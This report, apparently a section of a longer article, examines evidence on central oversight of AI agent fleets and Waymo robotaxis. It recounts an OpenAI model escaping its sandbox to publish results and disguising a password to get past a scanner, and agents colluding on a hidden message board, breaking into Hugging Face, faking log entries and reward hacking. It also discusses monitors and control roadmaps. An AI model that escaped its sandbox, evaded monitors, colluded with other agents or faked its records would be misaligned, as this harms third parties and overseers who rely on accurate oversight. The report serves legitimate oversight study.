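- *Share of actions outside the records* is the number of actions in the target systems' own logs that have no match in the central store, divided by all the agents' actions in those logs.
- *Review backlog* is the number of held actions and the age of the oldest.

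Missed harms are the hardest to count. If the invented fleet's two checks miss four harmful actions a day, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged actions to find one. Regularly inserting test cases gives a steadier estimate and also reveals when a monitor has stopped working. Wu's monitor once spent five days scanning jobs that were no longer running, while its log recorded success every day. Inserting one test case each morning would have exposed the failure within a day.

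The share of actions missing from the records needs a separate alarm, because the other measures can look healthy while it rises. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists actions outside the monitored systems as one cause of missed harm, along with gaps in the rules, tampering with the monitor and agents that work together. It also notes that records can arrive late, so the operator should allow time for delayed records before treating actions as unrecorded, then investigate any that are still missing.

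Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. People who review agents' actions do similar work, so a short backlog may not mean they are reviewing carefully. The operator could test this by adding a few simulated harmful actions to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. If that number rises while the backlog shrinks, the operator needs more reviewers or fewer alarms.

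## What fleets under central oversight have shown

Published accounts of working fleets rarely include these measures. Most describe what the agents did in an incident, who noticed and what the operator changed. Such accounts help explain how a service fails, but they show little about how often it works, because a harmful action that a gate stops usually leaves nothing to investigate.

Even routine figures tend to be counts of interventions. For example, the reviewer refused seven of the 10,000 sampled Codex actions from inside OpenAI, but that number does not measure how much harm got through.

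### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI has long monitored the coding agents that its own staff use, including the reasoning they write before they act. It gave a limited number of staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

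In one case, the model was competing on a public benchmark for training small language models efficiently. It was instructed to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's rules ask for a public post, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen it, and no gate applied afterward could have undone the disclosure. Six later record-setting entries cite the post.

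In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a password to fetch other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised the password and carried on. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. If the monitor detects that the model may be getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, wrote new tests based on the failures, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

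OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI does not report the number of cases, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, but two of its examples are less reassuring. In one, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' computing sessions. In the other, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. An operator that rates misses by their results will underestimate how dangerous they were.

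After OpenAI restored limited access, it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks. The monitor may have contributed, but the model and the users' controls had changed at the same time, and OpenAI had no comparison group without the monitor. On 20 July 2026, the day it published this account, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a kind of work that its monitoring of reasoning had mostly not covered.

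### The Hugging Face incident

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and the security company CrowdStrike checked its main findings. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

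OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a shared place to leave messages, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others.

These are the main occasions on which people could have noticed:

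| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared system | OpenAI took the system offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
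| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Passwords found at OpenAI matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended. The agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, not the attack on Hugging Face.

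Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI, the model's operator, despite having less information. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had caused them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems to have mattered more, since people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July. The June responders knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant it was. A more sensitive monitor would have sent more alerts to the same people, who would have set them aside.

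The response was also slow after OpenAI received the right alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. An agent created a new administrator account almost five hours later, and responders did not remove the agents' accounts and message boards until the early hours of 20 July.

### How training contributed

After the incident, OpenAI used its models to search the records of past training runs for similar behaviour. It found that training had rewarded agents for finishing tasks in unintended ways. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward.

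In one run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, increased sharply. Some of the agents in the July attack used a model trained while an earlier message board was in use.

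Pooled training can spread a bad habit as efficiently as a good one. A few agents found they could cheat by using shared systems. The reward depended only on whether they finished the task, so every later copy of the model was more likely to try the same thing. OpenAI found the trend only when it looked back.

The trouble was also concentrated, predictably, in the tasks that no model has solved. There are 198 of these among ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in. An operator that cannot monitor every agent closely could start with those that have been stuck on a task for a long time.

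### What the records held

METR's team worked with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million raw entries from the message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. It estimates that the transcripts include slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments restarted.

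The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked an entry so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes METR found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR's transcripts came from OpenAI, so it is unclear how the two findings fit together.

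The three investigators also had far too much to read in six days on site, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to AI agents and took some time to catch some of the agents' mistakes. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, which few operators could afford to spend on every run.

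METR took no payment and states that OpenAI removed nothing important from the report except where noted. But OpenAI set the period under investigation and selected the first 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI supplied a much broader set after METR pointed out the gaps, and METR substantially revised its findings as a result.

The agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence about what the agents did, but they have to rely mainly on OpenAI to know how well its monitoring performed.

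### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has tightened network access and extended its monitoring of reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour.

The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the run continued after an alert that nobody fully understood. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers a page. Notification and a decision could still take an hour in total, during which the agents would have exchanged about 550 more messages at their average rate.

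OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A monitor that read this reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to flag. In preliminary tests, Codex's reviewer also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

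However, OpenAI ran these checks itself, on an incident it already understood, and does not report how many harmless runs the monitor would flag. Paging someone would have helped only if they had acted on it. A fairer test would use incidents that were not used to design the monitor.

### Google DeepMind's plan

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind intends to oversee the agents that work inside Google. The AI Control Roadmap, published in June 2026, treats an agent like an employee who already has access to the office and might turn against the company. Other AI systems, which the company trusts more, review the agent's reasoning, plans and actions.

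The plan ties the amount of checking to what the agents can do. As models get better at evading detection, monitoring moves through four levels, from reading the agents' written reasoning to studying their behaviour and possibly the inner workings of the model. Three further levels set how quickly the company has to respond. A delayed review is enough for low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, but the most dangerous actions need a check that can block them.

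Shah and Flynn name three measures of success but give no values for them: *coverage* (the share of activity that the monitors see), *recall* (their detection rate for misbehaviour), and response time. If misbehaviour is equally common in seen and unseen activity, the share caught overall is coverage times recall, so monitors that see 90% of activity and catch 80% of the misbehaviour in it catch 72% of all misbehaviour. In July, better recall in OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents would have made no difference to an attack that came from research tests.

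Google DeepMind has built a prototype that reviews what coding agents have done and passes suspicious cases to people. It has analysed a million tasks, and most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to finish, with no sign of hostile intent. Shah and Flynn do not report how many events it flagged or how many of the flags human reviewers confirmed. The finding also covers only what the prototype can detect, and an agent that deliberately hid its actions would be less likely to be flagged.

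The prototype contributed to a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents. The monitor is meant to respond to problems such as accidental data deletion. Google DeepMind's announcement includes no results for it, so the roadmap is evidence of what a large company considers necessary, but not of what works.

A case at Meta shows why time to response belongs on the list. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent there exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone noticed. Even a quick response to a leak only limits how many people see the data.

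### Waymo's recalls

Robotaxis provide a different kind of evidence because the police, schools and other drivers can see what they do. Waymo must also report safety defects to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. These filings are mostly the company's own account, but they include dates and numbers that outsiders can compare with other records.

Each recall below was a change to software or operating limits that Waymo could make from the centre:

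| Fault | Central response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Update sent to all affected cars on 5–17 November 2025 | Most violations in a later inquiry came after the update |
| Driving into floodwater | Tighter weather limits and new maps on all affected cars by 20 April 2026 | Permanent fix still in development when Waymo filed the recall |
| Entering closed freeways | Freeway driving restricted, software update from 16 June, freeway driving resumed from 25 June | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes in October and November |
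| Entering closed freeway lanes | Tighter limits on 6 November and again on 10–11 November | Three entries on 9 November, then a halt to all freeway driving |
| Forgetting a police officer's signal to stop | Update completed on 6 November | Too recent to judge |

The school-bus recall comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of a whole fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. The update took 12 days to reach every affected car.

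A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

The update may have made a difference despite these counts. Waymo's service was expanding, and schools and police had reason to watch its cars more closely after the first reports, so recorded violations could have risen even if each car had become safer. A proper comparison would need the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update.

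Waymo's freeway recalls followed a similar pattern. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents behind the June recall, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. According to the filing (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo kept its restrictions on freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, cites eight cases from 1 October to 6 November, based on the November filing. Waymo then tightened its limits, and three more cases occurred on 9 November.

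Eight cases in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If cases had continued at that rate and been independent, the chance of three or more in the next three days would have been only about 3%. There is therefore no sign that the first set of limits worked. Three cases in one day also suggest a common cause, such as one badly understood construction site, as one would expect from cars that share a policy.

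The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and that Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US. Keeping cars off freeways is the clearest case of central control preventing harm, since a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, but it also reduces service the most.

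Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane cases. The police-signal fault caused a collision in May, when a car stopped correctly for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic and drove on. Waymo completed the update about six months later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the whole fleet.

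The floodwater recall shows how quickly central control can change thousands of cars. According to NHTSA (2026), all 3,791 affected cars had the temporary limits by 20 April, 11 days before the date of Waymo's report. That speed is an advantage, but somebody still has to recognise the problem and choose a limit that works.

Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Even an independent study confirming this would not show how much central oversight contributed. Good sensors or a cautious policy could produce the same result. Dependence on remote help also made matters worse during the San Francisco power cut. Measuring the contribution of oversight would require a comparison with similar robotaxis that operate without it.

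### The missing comparison

None of these operators has published a comparison of the same fleet with and without central monitoring. OpenAI's replay is the closest to this for software agents, but it was small and several safeguards changed at once. The 96-robot study compared fleet sizes and training methods, but did not test a monitor for detecting harm.

Such a comparison would take little extra work for common kinds of harm. Suppose the operator of the invented fleet puts a gate on 100 randomly chosen agents for a week and leaves the other 900 without one. With 20 harmful actions a day across the fleet, the 100 agents would normally cause about 14. If the gate stops 80% of them, about three remain. If the gate had no effect, a count of three or lower would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such trials. Staged release already creates two such groups, so the operator only has to choose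 the agents at random and publish the counts.

The counts for both groups should come from the same outside records, such as customers' complaints, and not from the monitor.

Rare disasters are much harder to study. If a fleet without effective monitoring had an incident like the one at Hugging Face once a year on average, it would have a 5% chance of going three years without one. An operator would therefore need three years without an incident before it could reasonably rule out luck. The operators of ten similar fleets could reach the same point in about four months by pooling their records, but only if they all reported every incident, including those that no outsider had noticed.

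They would also need investigations that go further than METR's did in August. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed investigations that would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
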